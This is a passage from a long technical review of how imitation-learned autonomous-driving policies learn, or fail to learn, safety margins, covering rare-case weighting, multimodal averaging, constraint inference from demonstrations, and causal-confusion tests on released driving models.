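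This is a scaling argument without a training run to test it, and some of its assumptions make learning harder. The labels of the rare inputs can be chosen independently at random, so learning one doesn't help the network predict the next. Driving is easier in this respect, because a policy that has learned to slow down for a child at the kerb has learned something useful about an adult there. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that the problem is worse for deeper networks.

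The training algorithm also affects how quickly a policy learns rare cases. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that rare classes slow plain stochastic gradient descent more than Adam, which scales each weight's adjustment based on the size of its recent gradients. Developers of driving policies often use Adam, so the estimate may be too pessimistic for them. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) finds that plain gradient descent has difficulty with rare classes even when it uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the only reason that rare cases are slow to learn. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where most driving contributes little to safety training and the rare critical events make gradient estimates vary widely.

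Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument too, since the article ends by directing readers to the company's own remedy. The article does accept that policies trained by imitation can work. The mathematics supports the claim that rare cases need disproportionately more data under these assumptions, but it doesn't show how much data any particular driving policy needs.

### Averaging over several valid actions

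When demonstrators respond to the same scene in different ways, squared error favours the average of their actions, as it did with the fifty parked vans. Suppose a crate 1 m wide lies in the middle of the road and the car is 1.8 m wide. Half the demonstrators pass 2 m to the left of the crate's centre and half pass 2 m to the right, so all of them clear it by 0.6 m. If the policy predicts the left-hand path, its squared error is 0 for half the recordings and 16 for the other half, an average of 8. If it predicts a path straight through the crate, its squared error is 4 for every recording, so the path that hits the crate has half the loss of a path that half the demonstrators took.

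An uneven split may not help. If 70% of the demonstrators go left, the average path runs 0.8 m to the left of the crate's centre, but the car needs 1.4 m to clear it. Averaging does less harm where demonstrators differ only in how much room they leave. If some give a cyclist 0.5 m and an equal number give 1.5 m, the average is 1.0 m, which is passable but less room than the careful drivers leave.

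Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, tackled this problem at General Motors by predicting more than one path. Their network outputs *K* bell curves over possible paths, each with a mean path μ, a spread σ and a weight π. Training increases the probability that this mixture gives to the recorded path *y*:

$$-\sum_{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x_n)\; \mathcal{N}\big(y_n \mid \mu_k(x_n), \sigma_k^2(x_n)\big)$$

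The car then follows the mean path of the bell curve with the largest weight. If one curve represents passing the crate on the left and another represents passing it on the right, the car passes on one side or the other.

Other networks generate a path from random noise, so they can produce many paths for the same scene. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compares such generators with ordinary regression on four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes. Regression failed every time because it averaged the routes. The generators found nearly all the routes, but on the two hardest tasks, with 16 routes each, they succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts. As the noise varies, their output shifts smoothly from a path left of an obstacle to a path right of it, so some noise values produce a path into the obstacle.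 A generator avoids this only if its output switches very sharply between routes.

This problem may be less common than the crate example suggests. Datres and colleagues estimated that standard simulated robot benchmarks have barely more than one type of valid action per situation, and regression performed competitively on them. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies on 28 behaviour-cloning benchmarks and attributed the success of generators mainly to the noise added in training and to computing the action in several steps. Neither study tested driving, where drivers regularly have more than one valid action when overtaking or merging.

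A policy needs to choose one valid action, even if it cannot reproduce the others. Datres and colleagues trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways. Regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while one policy that had learned only one of them succeeded 85% of the time.

A driving policy that commits to the most common option can still copy a bad habit that most drivers share, such as rolling through a stop sign. Each bell curve in the mixture is also symmetric, so the loss penalizes errors towards the crate as much as errors away from it. The loss is still summed over all frames, so rare situations have little effect on it.

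### Weighting the worst cases

To give rare situations more influence, Glassner and colleagues borrowed a measure of risk from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Instead of the average loss over all frames, they minimised the average over the worst α per cent:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = E\big[\,\ell \mid \ell > \nu_\alpha\,\big]$$

Here ν<sub>α</sub> is the loss that only the worst α per cent of frames exceed. In the earlier example, the hazardous frame accounts for about 9% of the total loss. If training uses only the worst 100 frames in every 1,000, that frame accounts for about half of the loss.

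Glassner and colleagues trained their network for one extra epoch on the tenth of frames with the largest errors. Its errors then rose slightly on easy frames and fell on hard ones. In TORCS, a racing simulator, they placed parked cars along the track, and collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to none. But they drove only about 480 miles, so the difference is roughly four collisions, and the test included no moving traffic. The method also emphasises frames the policy predicts badly whether or not they are dangerous, such as those in which a demonstrator pulls over for no visible reason.

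Kim and Choi, in *CARE Planner*, also use CVaR, but they apply it to moments within a predicted path instead of to rare frames. Their planner predicts several paths and a probability for each. For every moment *t* on a path, it calculates a risk *z*<sub>t</sub>, which rises as the clearance from the nearest road user falls towards and below a chosen margin. The tail risk of path *k* is the amount by which its worst moments exceed a high quantile *q*<sub>α</sub> of that same path's risks:

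$$r_k = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(z_t^{(k)} - q_\alpha(z^{(k)}),\, 0\big)$$

During training, the planner selects the path that best combines high probability with low tail risk, and fits that path to the recorded one. It also shifts probability away from paths with high tail risk. When driving, it follows the most probable path.

Kim and Choi tested the risk module on two planners in closed loop, using 261 difficult nuPlan scenarios where other vehicles react to the car. Higher scores are better.

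| Planner | Collision score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 88.11 | 81.50 |
| Basic planner with risk module | 89.52 | 83.82 |
| CAR Planner, their earlier design | 90.63 | 85.49 |
| CARE Planner, the same with risk module | 92.03 | 87.55 |

The module improved both scores for both planners. The 1.4-point gain in the collision score amounts to about four of the 261 scenarios, and Kim and Choi report no error bars, so the evidence for a real improvement is suggestive at best.

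The design leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Training still applies a symmetric Huber loss to the selected path, so it penalises deviations from the recording equally in either direction. It gives hazardous scenes no extra weight. The tail risk compares a path's worst moments with the path's own high quantile, so it is zero for a path that stays equally close to another car throughout. For example, a planner that stays 2 m behind the car in front for the whole path has no tail risk, but one that briefly comes close to a car and then moves away does. The designers also chose the margin in the risk calculation themselves rather than learning it from the demonstrations.

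A one-sided penalty addresses the symmetry more directly. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss of max(0, 0.3 − *d*), where *d* is the planned clearance in metres from the road edge or another vehicle. The loss is positive only when the clearance is below 0.3 m. It would be zero for both of the predicted paths past the cyclist, since even the nearer one leaves 0.4 m. The penalty discourages only clearances below the margin its designers specify, which may be much smaller than the demonstrator's.

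### What a perfect fit would achieve

A policy that matched the demonstrator exactly in every relevant situation would leave the cyclist 1.0 m, so these arguments do not show that imitation is incapable of reproducing a margin. Such a policy would make no errors, even in rare situations, so neither the symmetry of the loss nor rarity would matter. Averaging would remain a problem for squared error, but not for a sufficiently flexible likelihood loss. Datres and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, minimising that loss is equivalent to minimising the difference between the policy's distribution of actions and the demonstrator's. If 70% of demonstrators pass on the left, the policy also passes on the left 70% of the time and leaves the same margins they do, whether good or bad.

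The problem therefore comes from finite data and imperfect fit, and policies trained by imitation do learn safety margins in part. In the NAVSIM results that Shang and colleagues list, human driving scores 100 both for avoiding collisions and for time to collision. Transfuser, a network trained only on human paths, scores 97.7 and 92.8. A network that receives only the car's own motion scores 93.0 and 83.6, so imitation with cameras and lidar closes more than half of the gap to human driving on both measures. The human collision score is somewhat inflated, because the other road users repeat the movements they made around that same driver.

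Gao and colleagues found a larger improvement in closed-loop simulation. They took openpilot, a driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and follows other cars, and trained it further on human recordings. The only extra penalty was for coming too close to the edge of the road. Out of 433 simulated scenes, the number with a score of zero fell from 247 to 91. Much of this came from learning to follow a route, which openpilot could not do before, but front collisions for which the car was at fault also fell, from 38 to 15.

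When a policy fits its training data imperfectly, a low loss does not show which errors remain. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that planners with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, reached almost the same imitation loss and then differed substantially in closed loop, where small errors can build up. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) starts from the observation that two paths can have nearly identical imitation losses even though one is recoverable and the other ends in a collision. A developer who compares such policies by imitation loss alone cannot tell which keeps the safer margin.

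## When a safety margin can be inferred from demonstrations

A driver's choices can reveal a safety margin that the command labels do not state, especially when the driver gives something up to keep it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) build on this principle in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They infer that an action is probably forbidden if it would have served the demonstrator's goal better but the demonstrator never took it.

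Suppose a driver is waiting at a side road to join a stream of traffic. The driver lets several 3-second gaps pass, then takes a 6-second one. Waiting delayed the trip, so the driver presumably judged 3 seconds too short, and the shortest acceptable gap lies between 3 and 6 seconds. If the same driver later refuses a 4-second gap and takes a 5-second one, the range narrows to between 4 and 5. Another driver meets only 10-second gaps and pulls out at once every time, so the recording shows only that 10 seconds is enough. This driver's shortest acceptable gap could be 9 seconds or 2.

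Following distance is harder to infer this way. At 25 m/s, a driver who follows 10 m closer arrives 0.4 seconds sooner. Keeping the extra 10 m delays the driver so little that it is only weak evidence of a limit.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this reasoning. It needs a goal, written as a reward *r* for each situation and action, and a simulator in which a policy can pursue that goal. The unknown is a constraint function *c*, which assigns a cost to each situation and action. *J*<sup>π</sup>(*r*) is the total reward that a policy π can expect over a drive, with later rewards usually counting slightly less, and *J*<sup>π</sup>(*c*) is the total cost, calculated in the same way. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, alternate between finding a policy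 and adjusting the constraint:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J^{\pi}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\pi}(c) \le \beta$$

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J^{\pi}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\pi_E}(c) \le \beta$$

Here β is a fixed cost budget, Π is the set of policies found so far and π<sub>E</sub> is the demonstrator's policy. The upper formula finds the policy that collects the most reward within the budget. The lower one makes the cost of the policies in Π as high as possible while keeping the demonstrator within the budget. At the side road, the procedure would run as follows.

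1. Assume that the goal is to join the traffic as soon as possible.
2. Find the best policy without any constraint. It pulls into the first 3-second gap.
3. Compare it with the demonstrator, who let that gap pass.
4. Raise the cost of entering a 3-second gap until the policy exceeds its budget.
5. Find the best policy under the new constraint, and repeat until it waits for the 6-second gap as the demonstrator did.

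The procedure stops once the behaviour matches. If no 5-second gap ever came along, the final constraint might allow one or forbid it.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the two formulas lead to a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, provided that the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the demonstrator's reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the formulas find the right limit. The constraint used in the proof is a rescaled version of the reward, and it forbids any policy from earning more than the demonstrator. At the side road, this would be a rule against joining too soon, regardless of the size of the gap.

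The implemented version of the method replaces the search over all earlier policies with a weighted average and loses the guarantee. It still worked well on four small artificial tasks where the true constraint was known. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mean squared error was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two other methods.

The constraint is called soft because the budget applies to the average over many drives. The method therefore tolerates noisy sensors and occasional lapses by the demonstrator, but it also allows a policy to follow too closely on one drive if it keeps well back on others.

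### Time gaps inferred from motorway recordings

Gaurav and colleagues also applied the method to about 100 drives from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. The simulated car could only accelerate or brake, and its goal was to reach the far end of the road without a collision. The constraint function had two inputs, the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The researchers had therefore chosen what the margin should depend on, and the method only had to learn its size from the recordings.

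The inferred distance grew with speed, as a sensible margin should, from 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s to 125 to 150 m at 40 m/s. That is about 3 to 4 seconds of travel at either speed. The two comparison methods produced distances of up to 4.5 seconds at 40 m/s. All these distances are measured between the cars' centres, so the gap between bumpers is about one car length shorter.

Nobody knows the drivers' real limits, so these figures can't be checked directly. They are probably too large, since they are more than twice the mean motorway headway of 1.42 seconds reported earlier. Some of the recorded drivers were also in positions that the inferred constraint penalised heavily, although fewer than with the rival methods. The figures may be too large because few of the 100 drivers happened to be close behind another car, which would have left the method with little evidence that shorter gaps were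 acceptable.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods on limits the researchers had set themselves, so the correct answer was known. In a simulator built from highD, a car had to stay at least 20 m from other vehicles or, in a separate test, drive no faster than 40 m/s. The researchers trained a program to drive within each limit, kept only the drives that never broke it, and gave these to four inference algorithms as demonstrations.

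| Distance to the car in front | At 20 m/s | At 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred by Gaurav and colleagues | 60–80 m | 125–150 m |
| Inferred by the two rival methods | 60–80 m | 160–180 m |
| Two-second rule | 40 m | 80 m |
| Mean headway of 1.42 s | 28 m | 57 m |
| Limit set by Liu and colleagues | 20 m | 20 m |

The 20 m limit is a poor guide to safe driving. At 30 m/s, roughly the average speed in highD, it is a gap of two thirds of a second. Liu and colleagues also tried 40 m and 60 m, and 60 m matches the two-second rule at that speed. But even a program given these limits drove badly, because it kept leaving the road to preserve the gap. They chose 20 m because it made a workable test, so the large difference from the inferred 3 to 4 seconds doesn't show which figure is closer to what people do.

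The test does measure how well the algorithms recover a limit known to exist. Policies trained with the inferred constraints broke the 20 m limit in 19% to 41% of test runs, and the algorithm with the lowest rate produced a policy that often drove off the road. The demonstrations also broke the limit less often than human drivers would. In a simulated robot task, when Liu and colleagues added demonstrations that broke that task's limit, violations by the learned policies rose significantly.

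### Demonstrations of several tasks

An algorithm trained on demonstrations of only one task can wrongly infer that everything the demonstrator did not do is forbidden. Suppose every recorded commuter drives past a side street. The street may be dangerous, or it may just not be on their way. Recordings of people going to an address on that street would help tell which. If they drive in, the street is allowed, but if they park outside and walk, there is probably a reason not to drive there.

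Kim and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had no information about where the walls were. From demonstrations of one route, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Inferring a separate constraint from each task and then combining them also failed. A single constraint trained on demonstrations from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the maze. Because training included all ten tasks, this experiment did not test whether the constraint would hold on a new one.

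For new tasks, Kim and colleagues offer two mathematical results. Both assume that the same constraint and the same physics apply to every task.

One result gives conditions under which demonstrations determine everything about the constraint except its scale. There must be as many distinct demonstrator policies as combinations of situation and action. Each policy must be the best possible for its task, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must limit every one of them. Even a crude description of car-following, with 20 speeds, 40 distances and 5 pedal positions, would require 4,000 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this condition too strong to be a practical goal.

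The other result requires only that the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that the demonstrators respect the true constraint on average, and that this constraint is among those the learner considers. With enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint is nearly as safe as the demonstrators, averaged over new tasks from the same distribution, such as driving to another destination in the same city. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. The result does not cover scenarios outside that distribution, such as the first snowfall for a policy trained in summer.

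These methods also assume that the algorithm knows what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, remove this assumption. They require that every demonstrator is safe and that the unknown costs are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and position. Suppose one safe demonstrator spends 10% of the time within 20 m of another car, and another spends 20%. If their other features are the same, a policy that spends 15% of the time there must also be safe. More generally, their method allows any policy π whose average features **f** are a mixture of the demonstrators' features:

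$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

The method forbids any policy other than these mixtures, because it might be unsafe. That rules out staying farther from other cars than any demonstrator did, since the method has no information about whether more or less distance is safer. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to these mixtures may perform very badly on a new task.

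The method transferred in a simulated crossroads, however. Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints from left and right turns, then used them to train a policy to drive straight on. In another test, they inferred constraints among defensive drivers and applied them among aggressive ones. The resulting policies stayed within the true limits in both tests. With about 200 demonstrations they also drove well, although training sometimes found no permitted policy and the car stopped before the junction.

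They compared this with an idealised form of imitation that reused the demonstrator policy best suited to each goal. Imitation did better when nothing changed, but it did much worse when it had to go straight on, and it broke the limits among aggressive drivers. This is probably because a distance limit applies to the result of driving, so when other drivers behave differently, a planner can search for new actions that respect the limit, while a copied policy does no such search.

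This is the best evidence here that a margin can be inferred without a label and then used in a different scene. But the conditions were favourable, because the demonstrators were programs trained to obey exactly the kind of constraint the method infers, and the features included explicit signals for crashing and leaving the road. The method also applies the old limit to the new scene, which is a mistake if the new scene needs a larger one.

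### Fitted risk functions and PEDRA

Other researchers give danger a weight instead of a hard limit. In the Driver's Risk Field described earlier, the driver accepts any risk below a threshold. Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, assume instead that the driver always prefers less risk but also dislikes strong steering and pedal use. The probability that a driver in situation *x* chooses action *u* is

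$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\text{risk}(x'_u) - \text{cost}(u)\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big(-\text{risk}(x'_v) - \text{cost}(v)\big)}$$

where *x*′<sub>u</sub> is the situation a fixed time later if the driver keeps up that action. Risk rises near an obstacle, away from the centre of the lane and away from the target speed. If one action has a total of risk and cost that is lower by 1 than another's, it is about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

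The sum in the denominator covers about 400 combinations of acceleration and steering, so the fit depends on what the driver could have done instead. A driver who swerves around an obstacle gives up a central lane position and steady steering. The weight on obstacles must be large enough to explain why the driver swerved despite those losses.

Jensen and colleagues fitted the model to data from six students who drove a simulated road at night with a tyre lying in their lane at four points. The model predicted their positions to within a few metres up to 20 seconds ahead. It was less accurate about when they sped up or slowed down, which matters because many safety margins consist of slowing in advance. The road had no other traffic, so the study did not test following distance.

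In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi try to extract margins from a driver more directly, without comparing alternatives. They recorded people driving in the CARLA simulator, measured how much space each driver kept in front, behind, to the left and to the right, and trained a network to predict these four distances. While the car drives itself, the distances form an envelope around it, which expands on any side where a separate index indicates danger. If another vehicle enters the envelope, the system adjusts the planner's commands and may brake.

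Tian and Shi also set minimum margins that a driver's habits cannot reduce. The minimum is the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in front, 1 m behind, and the larger of 0.8 m and a quarter of the lane width at the sides.

Three profiles were created from drivers with different tolerance for risk, each from 15 minutes of driving, and tested on Bench2Drive. The table gives results for 44 routes on which the original planner had repeatedly crashed.

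| Driver profile | Collision rate | Frames that broke the safe-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| High risk tolerance | 85.3% | 30.3% |
| Moderate risk tolerance | 56.8% | 16.0% |
| Low risk tolerance | 53.0% | 7.3% |

The software and the lower bounds were the same for all three, so the differences probably come from the drivers' data. The drivers' margins, including the poor ones, therefore carried over from the recordings to the road. Even with the lower bounds, the car with the riskiest profile broke the safe-distance rule in almost a third of frames. The bounds fix the size of the envelope, but they don't guarantee that the car keeps others out of it.

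Across all 220 routes, the planner broke the rule in 22.9% of frames without PEDRA and in 3.1% with the low-risk profile. Tian and Shi did not test an envelope of fixed size, so some of this improvement may come from the lower bounds and the added braking. Their measure of similarity to the driver compares only the proportions of the four distances, so an envelope half as large on every side would get the same score.

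PEDRA learns the space a driver kept, which may be more than the driver required. If it measured gaps at junctions, it would assign a 10-second margin to a driver who had encountered only 10-second gaps.

### Why behaviour cloning does not make this inference

A policy cloned from the driver at the side road receives the label "wait" for the 3-second gaps and "go" for the 6-second gap. From these labels it can learn to copy the driver's choices at similar junctions. But it has no information that the driver gave something up by waiting, because the imitation loss only compares its action with the recorded one. The loss does not include what the driver wanted or an estimate of what would have happened if the driver had pulled out.

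Suppose another driver has parked beside the same road to make a phone call and lets both 3-second and 6-second gaps pass. Someone who knows that this driver isn't trying to join the traffic would learn nothing from this about which gaps are acceptable. But behaviour cloning gives each of the parked driver's "wait" labels as much weight as one from the driver who wanted to go. If the recorded situation does not distinguish the two drivers, the policy learns a mixture of their behaviour.

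The difference lies partly in how the policy is built. Jensen and colleagues maximise the probability of the recorded actions, as behaviour cloning does when it uses cross-entropy, but their policy has to calculate where each possible action would lead and how risky that would be. An ordinary neural network might learn to do a similar calculation internally, but its training doesn't require it to.

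Inferring a constraint does not necessarily produce a better driver than imitation does. Gaurav and colleagues say that the resulting policy may be better or worse, and that they have no definitive evidence either way.

### Preference, habit or constraint

Even when a driver clearly gives something up, the reason may be uncertain. A driver who refuses a 3-second gap may think it dangerous, dislike accelerating hard, or not want to make the car behind slow down. The driver may also have learned in a slow car and still wait for the gaps it needed. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. They avoid the problem by assuming that they know the reward.

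The distinction between a penalty and a constraint matters when the driver's goal changes. Suppose an algorithm explains a driver's refusal to enter a 3-second gap with a penalty of 10 points. That penalty would deter a driver who gains 5 points by joining sooner, but not one who gains 20. A constraint would stop both. Lindner and colleagues prove that when demonstrators have different goals but share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains all their behaviour.

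Observing the same driver with and without time pressure could help distinguish some of these explanations. If the driver accepts a 4-second gap only when late, the margin is at least partly a preference weighed against time. Refusing the gap even when late would make a fixed limit more likely. However, recordings of pedals and positions do not usually include whether the driver was late.

The algorithm's designer also has to decide how to treat situations that nobody demonstrated. The methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark are designed to find the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. If the demonstrator encountered only 10-second gaps, such a method would not forbid a 3-second gap. Lindner and colleagues' method would forbid it, along with many gaps that are safe. The recordings are consistent with both results, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing between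 them.

Mistakes by the demonstrator cause a further problem. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the demonstrations are not the best way to reach the goal, their method will find a constraint that makes them appear to be, which would turn a needless habit into a rule. Inferring too loose a limit is more dangerous. If a driver regularly pulls into 3-second gaps and forces the car behind to brake hard, the inferred limit is 3 seconds or less, and more recordings of the same driver will not correct it.

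## How a copied margin fails when the scene changes

A policy that reproduces a driver's margin in familiar scenes can still fail to keep it in new ones. It may have learned to respond to something that usually accompanied the hazard, such as the car's own speed, instead of the hazard. Its small errors may also carry the car into positions that no demonstration covers.

### Keeping a gap without responding to the car ahead

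In a recording, one car follows another at a distance of 40 m, both travelling at 20 m/s. While neither speed changes, a policy can match every label by holding its current speed. It keeps the 40 m gap with almost no imitation loss, even if it ignores the car ahead.

The difference appears when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². It stops within 25 m, which leaves the rear car 65 m to stop. A policy that responds at once needs to brake at 3.1 m/s². If it holds its speed for one second first, it needs 4.4 m/s², and after two seconds it needs 8 m/s². After three seconds only 5 m remain, and no car could stop in time.

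Researchers call this fault causal confusion, meaning that the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, applied it to realistic simulated driving. According to that paper, a learner cannot distinguish such cues from true causes using recordings alone. It needs either an explicit model of the causes or demonstrations collected while the learner itself is driving.

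### The stopped car that never restarts

Codevilla and colleagues trained a camera-based policy in the CARLA simulator to imitate a privileged expert, but the policy often stopped and then failed to move again. Red lights can cause this. If the expert waits at one for 30 seconds and the recorder stores ten labels a second, about 300 labels combine zero speed with no acceleration, and only the last few show the car pulling away. A policy that always stays still once it has stopped therefore matches the expert on almost all of these labels.

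They called this the inertia problem and measured it by counting test drives that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. On most tasks, the best policy had trained on only 10 hours. The additional recordings were mostly more of the same driving, so they also strengthened the false cue.

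A policy with this fault can look careful when judged by collisions alone. Two policies had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed. One braked less reliably and rear-ended other vehicles more often. The other crashed less, but it often stopped where nothing threatened it and ran out of time on more drives.

The policy also responded better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data. This suggests that a copied margin may be less reliable around unusual vehicles, even though avoiding them is just as important.

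To weaken the false cue, the researchers made the network predict the car's speed from the camera image as an extra task. The image features then had to include visible signs of how fast the car should go, such as free road or a traffic light. Some cars still failed to restart, but the success rate rose from 72% to 83% in ordinary traffic in the training town, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic in a new town with new weather.

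### Slowing that comes from averaged predictions

A policy can also slow down in the right place for a poor reason. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger examined the driving network TransFuser in CARLA in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). Their expert used only four target speeds: 29 km/h for regular driving, 18 km/h at junctions, 7 km/h near pedestrians and 0 for stopping. The trained network's speeds were spread over the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

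The network had to output a single path even when the expert's next action was uncertain, so it produced speeds between those the expert might have chosen. It slowed to 20.5 km/h at a green light that might have turned red. In another scene it slowed for a cyclist who might cut in, and the lower speed let it stop in time when the cyclist did.

To test how much this mattered, Jaeger and colleagues separated the choice of speed from the choice of path. The new network gave each of the four speeds a probability. If it gave 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the car would drive at 29 km/h if it used the most probable speed and at 17.4 km/h if it used the weighted average. Using the most probable speed led to 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, and using the weighted average reduced this to 0.83. The original network, which averaged without being designed to, had 0.70.

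So the averaging did prevent collisions. But it slows the car according to how often the demonstrator slowed in similar-looking scenes, regardless of how serious a collision would be. With the fifty parked vans described earlier, averaging hardly lowered the speed. If the network wrongly assigned full probability to normal driving, the car would not slow at all. The experiments also covered only speeds below 35 km/h, where a small reduction may be enough to avoid a crash.

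Jaeger and colleagues found another false cue in the route instructions. CARLA gives a policy target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. TransFuser had learned to steer straight at the next point. This often helped by returning a car to its lane after it had drifted. But if the next point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and entered the opposite lane. Using a decoder that preserved the positions of objects and adding training images taken from shifted and rotated viewpoints reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

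### How a 2026 training recipe treats the same faults

Developers still design against the faults these earlier experiments exposed. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes py123d_garage v0.2, an open training recipe for a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters. The policy trains purely by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. KE:SAI names the car's own speed and the target points as likely sources of false cues. It warns that a policy that relies on its own speed will brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

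The recipe withholds both inputs until the network has learned to work without them.

1. In pretraining, the network learns only perception, by mapping the road and locating other road users.
2. In midtraining, a planner learns to drive from those features and the car's speed, still without target points.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. The recipe removes each point with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the training samples have none, and the planner must still drive from the camera images.

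The policy also receives an image from one second earlier, which helps it estimate how other vehicles are moving. This could reduce its reliance on the car's own speed, since the two images can show a gap closing. But they also show how fast the car is moving, and Jaeger and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found false cues in image sequences too.

To avoid averaging, KE:SAI trains the planner to generate one of the possible paths instead of their mean, which keeps it from driving between two lanes at a fork. This might also remove the accidental slowing that protected TransFuser, because a planner that plans only for the most likely future would not slow for a less likely one. The 2023 results from choosing the most probable speed suggest this risk is real, though the two networks are very different.

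KE:SAI reports that the finished policy performs on par with the best comparable imitation policies on six benchmarks. These results, which are the developers' own, are good evidence that the policy drives well, but benchmark scores cannot establish that it brakes because of the car in front.

### Changing only the hazard or only the cue

A more direct test shows the policy the same scene twice with one thing changed. If removing a pedestrian leaves the plan the same, any slowing in the plan was not a response to the pedestrian. If changing the lighting alters the plan, the policy is responding to something that should hardly matter.

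In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving policies on 246 real scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian close to the car's path. They erased the pedestrian from the camera image in one version and made the image look like night in another. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after erasure and in 89.9% after the lighting change. For every policy, the lighting change moved the planned path farther on average than erasing the pedestrian did.

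The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so an unchanged plan was often correct. To test cases that required a response, Yang and colleagues also ran the policies with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s. Across the six policies, they found 787 cases in which the plan made with the pedestrian hidden would have come within 1 m of where the pedestrian later walked. They counted a response as avoidance if showing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) met both conditions.

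The plans that did move at the recorded speed were about as likely to lose clearance from the pedestrian as to gain it. Out of 121, 43 gained clearance and 42 lost it. The plans also did not respond more strongly when the situation required more braking.

In another set of scenes from Boston and Singapore, the researchers compared how far each policy planned to drive with how far the human drove. They also calculated a hazard sensitivity score from −1 to 1, which averages four measures of whether the pedestrian's presence made the plan safer, such as whether it avoided contact or stayed at least 1 m away for longer.

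| Driver | Planned distance, as a multiple of the human's | Hazard sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Human | 1.00 | 0.57 |

DiffusionDrive plans to drive only half as far as the human, which keeps it away from many pedestrians whether or not it responds to them, so a score based on collisions would make it look cautious. AutoVLA covers a normal distance but hardly changes its plan for the pedestrian.

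The gap between the policies and the human is probably smaller than the table suggests. The human drive had already been recorded and could not be repeated without the pedestrian, so the human score compares the recorded path with the policies' own plans and includes every other difference between human and policy. SimLingo was at a disadvantage with real images because it had trained in a simulator. The test was also open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds, so it did not count any braking a policy would have done later. Telling a policy that a stationary car is moving may also confuse it if it uses several images.

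Yang and colleagues also chose policies with different designs and training data, so their result describes current driving policies and does not isolate the effect of behaviour cloning. Still, a policy that had learned a safety margin should have moved away from the pedestrian far more often than once in fifty cases.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tried the opposite change in a simulator by removing other vehicles at random. The policies drove worse, although fewer vehicles should make driving easier. A policy that needs irrelevant cars around it to drive well has probably learned to use them as cues, for example for where the road goes or how fast to travel.

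### Looking for danger inside the network

Researchers can also investigate a policy by examining the numbers its network computes between the camera and the controls. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some fact about the scene from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

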